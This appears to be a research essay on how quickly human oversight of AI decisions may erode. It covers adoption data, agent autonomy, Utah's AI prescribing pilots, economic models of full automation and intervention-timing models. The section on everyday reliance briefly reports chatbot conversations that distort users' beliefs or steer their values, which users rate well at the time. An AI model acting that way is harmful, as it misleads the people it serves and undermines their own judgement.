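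Europe's figures are similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The log-odds rose by 0.58 from 2023 to 2024 and by 0.47 from 2024 to 2025.

AI adoption is higher among individual workers than among firms. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of US workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025. Use outside work grew faster, from 36% to 50% of adults.

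### Autonomy

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that customers built on its Claude models. The median time Claude Code works before stopping is about 45 seconds and has barely changed. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in many beginners.

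The growth was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released better models. Anthropic infers that people were letting Claude do less than it could, so autonomy can rise as quickly as trust does, even without technical progress.

Trust seems to rise with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise an AI that works quickly, but it catches only the mistakes that someone notices in time.

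Averages can hide this change. Suppose experienced users skip approval in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%. If newcomers come to account for half of all sessions, the average drops from 40% to 30%, even as each person grants more autonomy than before. The average would climb again once user growth slows.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are very uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic can't see whether someone reviews the work later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals or courts.

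How often people delegate to AI, rather than work alongside it, varies with the group of users studied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use through Anthropic's developer interface followed automation patterns, with companies often delegating whole tasks. Webull reports on a later study of conversations with Claude, in which people set the direction in nearly three quarters of cases. These findings are compatible because a company that builds software around a model has usually decided in advance to automate the task, while someone in a chat has to type each request.

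The fastest changes are inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI estimated in November that coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Such a change could greatly affect the overall rate, because agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that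 serves models to users. If a team split its requests evenly between these two jobs, 52% would succeed. If it learned to send three monitoring tasks for every coding task, about 66% would succeed with no improvement in the agents.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The table converts these changes to the scale of the earlier tables.

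| Measure | Period | Change | Yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers using generative AI at work | August 2024 to November 2025 | 33% to 41% | 0.28 |
| US firms using AI | Winter 2025–26 to spring 2026 | 18% to 21% | about 0.5 |
| EU enterprises using AI | 2023 to 2025 | 8% to 20% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI agents' unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 1.8 |
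| OpenAI agents' unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 2.2 |
| Anthropic research work led by Claude | February to August 2026 | under 1% to 26% | over 7 |

None of these rates measures the selection advantage of dropping oversight. Success rates measure what agents can do, and humans supervise even the work that Claude leads. The lower rows also describe some of the most enthusiastic users, who build the tools themselves and seldom need a regulator's permission to use them.

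The pace at these companies could still affect everyone else if it speeds up AI itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but METR had no controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

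### Everyday reliance

People can also hand over judgement in private, where no employer or regulator decides how much human review to keep. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that risked leading users to form a distorted picture of reality, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion about a colleague, tell the user what to think of that colleague, or write an email accusing the colleague.

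*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* reports severe disempowerment potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common. These rates measure the risk of harm, because most of any actual harm would have happened after the conversation ended.

According to an Anthropic study, the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is rising. Users tend to rate these conversations well at the time but poorly when they appear to have acted on them. Training models on immediate ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage such conversations. But the study concerns individuals' judgement, and a society whose members make their own decisions well could still lose its influence over the economy and the state.

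### Utah's schedule for withdrawing doctors

Utah lets companies reduce oversight of AI on a published schedule. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

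The schedule is based on the number of patients, so demand determines the speed. With ten new patients a day, advance approval would end after ten days and full review after fifty, but with a hundred a day, these would take one day and five days. The share of new patients whose prescriptions need advance approval falls from 100% to zero at the 101st patient, whereas the declines in the replicator model are gradual.

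A hundred patients are enough to find common mistakes. If the software erred with one patient in 20, physicians would almost certainly see it happen in the first stage. If it made a particular serious error with one patient in 1,000, they would have a 10% chance of seeing it among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. Accepting the risk of missing such an error may be sensible for acne creams, since most mistakes should be mild and reversible, but it would be much harder to defend for heart drugs.

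The size of the weekly sample also matters a lot. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week covers a fifth of the total if the service writes 100 and a fiftieth if it writes 1,000. Sampling a fixed percentage would avoid this, but the company would have to pay for more of the physician's time as the service grew.

Earlier in 2026, Utah had let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 chronic-condition drugs. Accounts differ on how many renewals physicians must check. According to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, they verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. If there were a dozen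 classes, Dinsmore's version would mean 3,000 advance checks instead of 250.

The two companies prescribe different drugs, so Nolla's smaller numbers don't show that Utah is relaxing its standards. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, nevertheless calls the approach a flawed playbook and notes that similar pilots are due to follow. People still oversee the programme, since the state can tighten the terms or end a pilot, but they have given up most of their oversight of individual prescriptions.

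### When review becomes the slow step

Utah's regulators decided in advance to withdraw review. Elsewhere, pressure to withdraw it may grow simply because AI gets faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

Suppose a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. A company that skips review can finish 1.25 times as many programs in the same time. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, each program takes 0.8 hours to write and still takes two to review, so skipping review lets the company finish 3.5 times as many. The company now has a much stronger incentive to skip review, even though review is no slower or more expensive than before. Using AI to speed up review would weaken that incentive, but people would then be relying on AI to check AI's work.

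This calculation covers output, not growth, and it leaves out the harm bad programs cause. But it suggests that s, the selection advantage of dropping review, may rise as AI becomes more capable instead of staying constant.

### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how fast organisations and laws change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

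The Census figures fit this view fairly well. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, about four in five US firms still reported no recent use of AI, and many of the others may use it only for minor tasks. Anthropic's finding that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle also fits this view.

Critics doubt that institutions will set the pace. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. The US surveys give this some support, since they show workers ahead of firms in using AI. AI could also do much of the adapting itself, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories. But professionals who use AI informally usually remain responsible for the result.

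People might lose oversight of AI decisions quickly even if adoption is slow. The share of all decisions that AI makes without review is the share AI makes multiplied by the fraction of those that go unreviewed. If AI makes 20% of decisions and 30% of those go unreviewed, then AI makes 6% of all decisions without review. If adoption doubled over ten years and the unreviewed fraction stayed the same, that share would rise to 12%. If firms instead stopped reviewing the decisions AI already makes, it would rise to 20% at once, and could go no higher until adoption grew.

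Forecasts of AI's abilities vary just as widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines this as a system that can do the kinds of mental work a typical person can. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a company target and covers only one occupation.

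In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. Legg and the panel could both be right, because a system could match a typical person at most mental tasks long before it outdid 90th-percentile diagnosticians, tax lawyers and composers.

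Human oversight could end before or after either milestone. Utah has withdrawn most physician review from a system that needs to be good at only one narrow task, and the law could still require a human signature after AI surpasses every professional.

### What nobody has measured

No public data series tracks how much faster organisations grow when they drop human review, which is the input required for the replicator equation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee its own agents and intervene in their actions. This is a welcome start, but it covers one company and doesn't compare firms that keep human review with firms that drop it.

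The comparison would need growth records from otherwise similar firms, some that review AI decisions and some that don't. Suppose unrelated factors give firms' yearly growth rates a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point advantage in one year at two standard errors would then take about 70 firms in each group, and a 2-point advantage would take about 1,800. A national survey could reach that many by adding a question or two. A harder problem is that firms choose whether to review, and those that stop may be growing quickly for other reasons. Data from one good year would also leave out the rare, expensive errors that review is meant to prevent.

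Firms' expectations of what they will gain from AI would be a poor substitute for data on its actual effects. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. In late 2023, firms also expected AI use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their later predictions were closer.

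The data also don't measure the quality of the human review that remains. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within five seconds counts as a human in the loop, just like one who reads the file. In the study that Webull reports, people varied in how much of Claude's output they understood, so their involvement may not always have amounted to oversight. A useful data series would record how often reviewers change a decision and how often they catch errors planted to test them.

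Even a perfect data series would need time to show how far AI use will spread. The rise from 18% to 21% of US firms over five months fits a curve that eventually reaches every firm and a curve that levels off at 30% equally well. Five months later, the first would be at 24.3% and the second at 23.5%, a smaller difference than the three-point range of the Census readings between December and May. After ten years, they would be at 96% and 30%. The curves would be five points apart by the second half of 2027, so the survey could probably rule one out by then if the Census Bureau keeps its question the same. It would take longer to tell whether use was heading for 60% or 100%, and the rate could change in the meantime, as it did when Eurex's gains, slow at first, sped up sharply.

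## How long is the path in economic models of full automation?

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. In many economic models of full automation, it ends at zero. Some of these models reach full automation within five years, others take most of a century, and several give no date.

### Why the labour share goes to zero in some models

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make with its machines, K, and its labour, L. A common one is

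Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can stand in for people. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by σ%. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, and the same goes for machines. Machine income divided by labour income is then (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

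Suppose K and L start out equal, so that labour gets half of all income, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 2, income from machines becomes ten times income from labour, and the labour share falls to 9%. If σ is 1, the labour share stays at 50%. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 99%, because machines have become plentiful and an extra one is almost useless without a person to work with it.

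When σ is above 1, the log-odds of the labour share fall each year by the growth rate of machines per worker times (σ−1)/σ. This product plays the same role as the selection advantage s. If machines per worker grow by 3% a year, the labour share approaches zero whether σ is 2 or 1.1, but falling from 50% to 1% takes about 300 years in the first case and about 1,700 years in the second.

But σ may well be below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for machines and labour, and at that level adding machines alone would raise the labour share. Most models in which the labour share falls to zero therefore rely on automation, which lets machines do tasks that only people could do before. Whether the share reaches zero depends mainly on whether machines can eventually do every essential task.

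Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add automation to the formula through Φ, the share of tasks that machines can do. When σ is 0.5, output Y satisfies 1/Y = Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L. The table applies this equation to ten units of machines (K) and one unit of labour (L). A wage of 1 equals what one person could produce without machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
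|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and their work becomes more valuable as everything else becomes abundant. Once machines do more than about 70% of tasks, people crowd into so few tasks that their wages fall. At 91%, the remaining human tasks no longer need the whole workforce, so some people compete with machines for the same work and everyone earns what a machine earns. The fall from the highest wage to the lowest takes 21 years if machines take over one percentage point of tasks a year, and about four years if they take over five.

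The labour share is still above zero in the last row of the table. It approaches zero only as the economy keeps building machines. If the number of machines grows by 3% a year, the share takes about 76 years to fall from 9% to 1%.

### Wages that collapse before the last task

Korinek and Suh simulate several paths that start with machines doing 61% of tasks and labour receiving 66% of income. On one path machines can do every task after 20 years, and on another after five. These durations are assumptions based on a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

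The simulations are more informative about what happens during the transition. On the 20-year path, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. On the five-year path, they collapse after about three years, when roughly a sixth of tasks cannot yet be automated. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages end about 64% below their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

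Wages depend on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast the economy builds machines. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy in which some tasks are always too complex for machines, but the share of such tasks shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The share approaches zero at any pace, but the pace determines whether wages keep growing or fall. If 1% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, the paper's "business as usual" case, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. Assuming a constant savings rate, wages grow fastest when 9% are automated each year. Above 18%, the economy can't build machines quickly enough to keep labor scarce, and wages fall to the machine level and stay there.

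At paces between 9% and 18%, people get steadily richer while the labour share disappears. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. (Korinek and Suh's 2024 draft gives a long-run labour share of one for this range, but the growth rates in the same draft imply zero.)

A collapse in wages can also be temporary. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse as they do on the five-year path, then start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again. An observer in year five could easily mistake the temporary collapse for the long-run result.

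The business-as-usual result is also fragile. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that accounts for a tenth of income. Machines still take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but wages now peak after about ten years, and labour permanently stops being scarce after 25 years.

All of these simulations let people move freely to whatever work remains. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that workers move slowly, partly because AI affects many jobs that need similar skills, so a displaced data analyst's most natural alternatives are also under threat. During the gradual automation of recent decades, changes in employment absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand between occupations. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, changes in employment would absorb less than a third at first, and relative wages in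 the affected jobs would fall more sharply. A short path can therefore be worse for workers than a long one, even if both automate the same tasks.

### What governs the approach to Restrepo's limit

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a more general result, assuming that AGI can do any work given enough computing power (compute) and that compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless this work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's possible examples include energy production, logistics and decision making. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it.

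Machines eventually do all bottleneck work. If people kept some of it for themselves, their part would stay about the same size while everything else expanded, and at some point it would pay to put computers on it as well. From then on, human labour and compute add to output separately instead of multiplying each other. A worker earns at most the value of the compute that could do the same job, and the labour share can't exceed

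human compute / (human compute + total compute),

where human compute is the amount needed to replicate everyone's work. As total compute grows, this ceiling falls to zero.

Restrepo gives no dates but gives figures that allow a rough estimate. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. For eight billion people, compute would have to grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million for the ceiling to reach 1%. Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, the ceiling would reach 1% in 62 to 80 years. If compute doubled every year, it would take 23 to 30 years. The ceiling applies only once AGI exists, and better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to replace a person.

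The shape of the path depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. If algorithms are the constraint, firms already have the compute they need and automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Wages then jump up or down, and workers whose last remaining task is automated take a sudden pay cut.

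Restrepo also proves that people as a group earn at least as much after AGI as in an economy with no compute. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh because it doesn't compare full automation with partial automation. In the table above, the wage is 1 with no automation and 1 with full automation, but it is 4.7 at 70% automation, so workers who start from there lose most of their wage. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), makes the related objection that it isn't clear whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation.

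Thompson and colleagues also argue that the transition could be very long, so it may matter more than the end state. AI may be able to do a task long before it can do it cheaply. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that for some of these tasks, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Suppose that AI costs a thousand times as much as a person for some task. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The AI would become as cheap as the person in 18 years at the faster rate and 90 years at the slower one. The efficiency of language-model algorithms rose much faster, by about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. At that pace the same gap would close in about six years,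 though Restrepo's limit is the same at all three rates.

### Essential tasks that machines can't do

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) changes one of Restrepo's premises by assuming that machines can never do at least one essential physical task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are hard for computers, while logic is comparatively easy. Bara divides the economy into cognitive and physical work. If σ is 1 and physical work accounts for half of production, the labour share settles at 50% instead of zero.

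If physical work is expensive but possible to automate, the labour share still goes to zero, but it takes a long time. In Bara's example, compute grows by 22% a year. After 11.5 years, machines can do all the cognitive work and the labour share drops to 50%. They can do all the physical work after 92 years.

The dates aren't reliable. Bara uses 10²² operations per year for the world's AI capacity, but the paper's introduction gives that figure per second, which would make both dates 86 years earlier. The example also has only half a million workers, and a workforce of 3.5 billion would make both dates 44 years later. Neither correction changes the interval between them, because it depends only on how much more compute physical work needs and how fast compute grows. Bara assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much, so the interval is 81 years if compute grows 22% a year and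 23 years if it doubles annually.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and they call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, which means one task can't easily replace another. If machines became infinitely productive at the cognitive work that makes up a third of the US economy, output in their model would rise by less than 20%, because the other tasks would limit it.

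Jones and Tonetti then simulate three long-run scenarios. If machines can eventually do every task, the labour share falls to zero. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, it rises towards 100%, because machine output becomes so abundant that almost all income goes to the people doing the scarce remaining tasks. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the labour share settles at about 64%.

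They run these simulations at two speeds. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines improved at a given task about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If that continues, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the growth paths under the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Decades of data would not be enough to tell which limit the economy was approaching. The same is true in Atkinson's model, where capital's share could barely change for a century on its way to zero.

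In the computer industry, the difference was 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040 and income would become infinite around 2060, unless some essential task always needed people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model would stop applying at about that date.

The speed depends heavily on how strongly automation speeds up further automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number, F. In a simplified version of their model, growth that starts at g a year explodes after 1/((F−1)g) years if F is above 1. With the computer industry's F of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, the formula gives 23 years, though the full simulation takes about 40. With an F of 1.1 and the same initial growth, it gives 238 years. Private business has an F of 0.95, so growth never explodes but rises very slowly towards 19% a year.

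Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They warn that the numbers are preliminary.

Critics mostly object to the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how severe each side thinks these bottlenecks are. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

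Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that even if weak links slow growth, they may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can do enormous damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made people much richer.

### Long tails and new tasks

Automation can also be quick at first and then very slow. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI systems that learn from the data that economic activity produces. Data from one task can help to automate similar tasks, so automation may spread quickly through a few closely related industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere. If every task is linked to every other through a chain of such spillovers, machines do every task in the limit.

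But with a fixed stock of machines, people's share of tasks falls only as a power law. For example, a share proportional to 1/t that is 10% after ten years would be 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 1,000. If the share instead fell exponentially, from 10% to 1% in ten years, it would reach 0.1% ten years later. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, growth explodes in finite time, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

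In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), the length of the transition depends on which workers build the AI. AI can't replace complementary workers, such as the engineers who build it. It can replace substitutable workers, such as routine coders, although they can also help to build it. The transition begins when AI becomes productive enough to compete with substitutable workers and ends when it has taken over all their work outside the AI industry.

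Jackson and Kanik measure this path by how much AI productivity must rise, not in years. In their main example, complementary workers do half of the work of making AI, and productivity must rise 1.7-fold over the transition. By the same formula, it must rise 14-fold if they do 90% of that work and about 190-fold if they do 99%. If AI productivity grew by 10% a year, these transitions would take about 6, 28 and 55 years. If only complementary workers can make AI, the transition never ends, and the wages of substitutable workers keep falling. A monopoly in AI also slows the transition, because the monopolist charges more and sells less.

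New kinds of work could stop the labour share from reaching zero. Korinek and Suh doubt that this would help for long, because they see new jobs as new combinations of basic tasks that machines will learn anyway. "Prompt engineering", for instance, consists of reading, writing and judging. If new work does keep appearing, people's long-run share of tasks depends on how fast machines take over human tasks and how fast new human tasks replace those done by machines. If people start with 60% of tasks, machines take over 6% of people's tasks each year, and new human tasks replace 4% of machines' tasks each year, people's share settles at 40%. If new tasks replace 9% instead, it stays at 60%. If new tasks arrive only after a ten-year delay, people's share first drops to about a third and then recovers to one of these levels. With σ at 1 and equally important tasks, the labour share would follow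 the same path.

### The models compared

| Model | Long-run result | Duration | What controls the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Labour share zero | 5 or 20 years to full automation, with wages collapsing earlier | Assumed date of AGI and the speed of building machines |
| Restrepo | Labour share zero | None given | Growth of compute and progress in algorithms |
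| Bara | Zero, or 50% if an essential physical task stays human | 11.5 years for cognitive work, 92 for physical | Compute growth and the cost of automating physical work |
| Jones and Tonetti | Zero, about 64% or 100% | Around 2060, or beyond 2100 | How much faster machines improve than people |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Machines do all tasks | No date, but a very long tail | Diminishing returns to data and spillovers between tasks |
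| Jackson and Kanik | AI replaces substitutable workers outside the AI industry | Measured in AI productivity | Complementary workers' part in making AI |

Restrepo's limit is compatible with almost any of these durations. The shortest ones also depend the most on assumptions, since Korinek and Suh chose the five-year figure before running the simulation.

### Bargaining power and oversight

According to Restrepo, the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but after AGI "we would not be missed". In the worked example, if half of the workforce goes on strike when machines can do half of all tasks, output falls by 48%. When machines can do every task, the same strike reduces output by 5%, and by 0.05% once there are a hundred times as many machines.

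In a competitive market, the labour share measures how much a small strike would reduce output. With a labour share of 11%, losing 1% of workers reduces output by about 0.11%. A falling labour share is therefore good evidence that people are losing bargaining power, which is one of the two sources of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the labour share understates the power of all workers acting together. In these models, even with a labour share of 11%, a complete strike stops all production until machines can do every essential task.

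Some workers can also lose much of their share of income while labour's total share stays the same. In Jackson and Kanik's competitive model, all income goes to workers at every stage, because AI is itself a product of labour. But in their main example, substitutable workers' share falls from a third to a sixth, and it approaches zero if only complementary workers can make AI.

Human oversight can move in the opposite direction from the labour share. In Bara's economy, workers keep half of all income forever because somebody has to do the physical work, but computers do all the cognitive work, which would presumably include reviewing decisions. A nurse or an electrician could be well paid and still take every instruction from a machine. But a few thousand inspectors with the legal power to shut down any AI system would earn a negligible share of national income. Restrepo lists judicial work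 among the tasks that people might keep, and Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may reserve the jobs of judges and lawmakers for people. People could hold these jobs even with a labour share close to zero.

People could also keep influence by owning shares in the machines, so the labour share has to be read alongside who owns the capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country modelled on Britain that imports its AI. Foreign owners end up with about 70% of the country's capital stock, even though the AI's owners charge a constant eighth of output for it. If that charge rises as automation spreads, foreign owners end up with almost all of the capital stock.

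Restrepo assumes that people earn what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how workers are paid. If owners could pay workers less than they add to output, the labour share could fall well before machines could do the work.

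## Could shocks or policy arrive first?

The models described so far assume that nothing interrupts the process. But an election, a war, a court ruling or an accident could change its course long before it nears its end. One way to model this is to compare the time until an important threshold, such as the day when people review fewer than half of all decisions, with the time until the first event that would keep the process from reaching it.

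### The two clocks

A hazard rate, h, can describe the uncertain timing of such events. It is the chance per year that an effective intervention happens if none has happened yet. If h is constant, the chance of no intervention within T years is e^(−hT).

Suppose the selection advantage of dropping review, s, is 0.5 a year. The share of work under review then takes 9.2 years to fall from 99% to the 50% threshold. If s is 0.1 a year, it takes 46 years. If h is 0.05, an effective intervention comes after 20 years on average, and the chance that none arrives before the threshold is 63% in the first case and 10% in the second. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured h or s.

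Uncertainty about h makes a long wait less reassuring. Suppose someone thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or zero. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of no intervention within 46 years is now just over 50%, because in half of the cases nobody ever intervenes. Each year without an intervention also makes it more likely that h is zero. After 20 such years, this person should think there is only a 12% chance that h is 0.1.

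### When the power to intervene shrinks

Intervening may be harder late in the process than early on. Officials who no longer review decisions may not notice that something is wrong, and a ministry that has lost its experienced staff may be unable to switch its software off. A constant hazard leaves this out. A simple way to include it is to make the hazard h times x, where x is the share of work still under human review.

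The total hazard over all future time is then h multiplied by the area under the curve of x. According to the replicator equation, x changes at the rate −s·x(1 − x), so x dt equals −dx/(s(1 − x)). Adding this up from the starting share x₀ down to zero gives an area of −ln(1 − x₀)/s. The chance that no intervention ever comes is therefore

e^(h·ln(1 − x₀)/s) = (1 − x₀)^(h/s).

With x₀ = 0.99 and h = 0.05, this is 63% at s = 0.5 and 10% at s = 0.1, again as illustrations. These almost exactly match the earlier figures because the area under the curve is 4.61/s years, and the share takes 4.60/s years to fall to 50%. People therefore have about the same chance whether their power fades along with their oversight or stays full until half of the oversight is gone and then disappears all at once.

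The two speeds appear in the formula only as the ratio h/s. If AI made both the loss of oversight and the response to it ten times as fast, the outcome would come sooner, but the chance of a rescue would stay the same. That chance would fall if firms sped up and legislatures didn't, so a forecast that AI will speed up change in general is not by itself a reason for pessimism without knowing which of the two it speeds up more.

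The next table gives the chance that no intervention ever comes if none has come by the time the share falls to each level listed, with h still at 0.05.

| Share still under review | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 90% | 32% | 79% |
| 50% | 71% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% | 99% |

At s = 0.1, the fall from 99% to 90% takes 24 years and uses up half of people's total opportunity to intervene.

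That may overstate how much people would do in those early decades, because few voters campaign against a problem they can't see. If an intervention requires both visible losses and enough remaining power, the hazard might be k·x(1 − x), which is highest when half of the oversight is gone. The chance that no intervention ever comes is e^(−k·x₀/s). With k = 0.2, which makes the highest hazard 5% a year, the chance is 67% at s = 0.5 and 14% at s = 0.1. These figures are close to the earlier ones, but the fall from 99% to 90% now accounts for only a tenth of the opportunity to intervene, so a long quiet period at the start helps much less.

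### Pauses, resets and rules

The calculation treats every effective intervention as final, but interventions differ in what happens afterwards.

- **A pause** stops the share from falling for d years. The fall then continues as before, so the pause delays every later milestone by d years and leaves the equilibrium where it was.
- **A reset** moves the share back up. If a court order made firms rehire reviewers and raised the share from 50% to 90%, the log-odds would rise by 2.2. The same pressure as before would return the share to 50% in 22 years at s = 0.1 and in 4.4 years at s = 0.5.
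- **A rule** changes the payoffs, for example by making firms pay for errors that a reviewer would have caught. If it makes review profitable, s changes sign, and the share heads for 100% for as long as the rule lasts.

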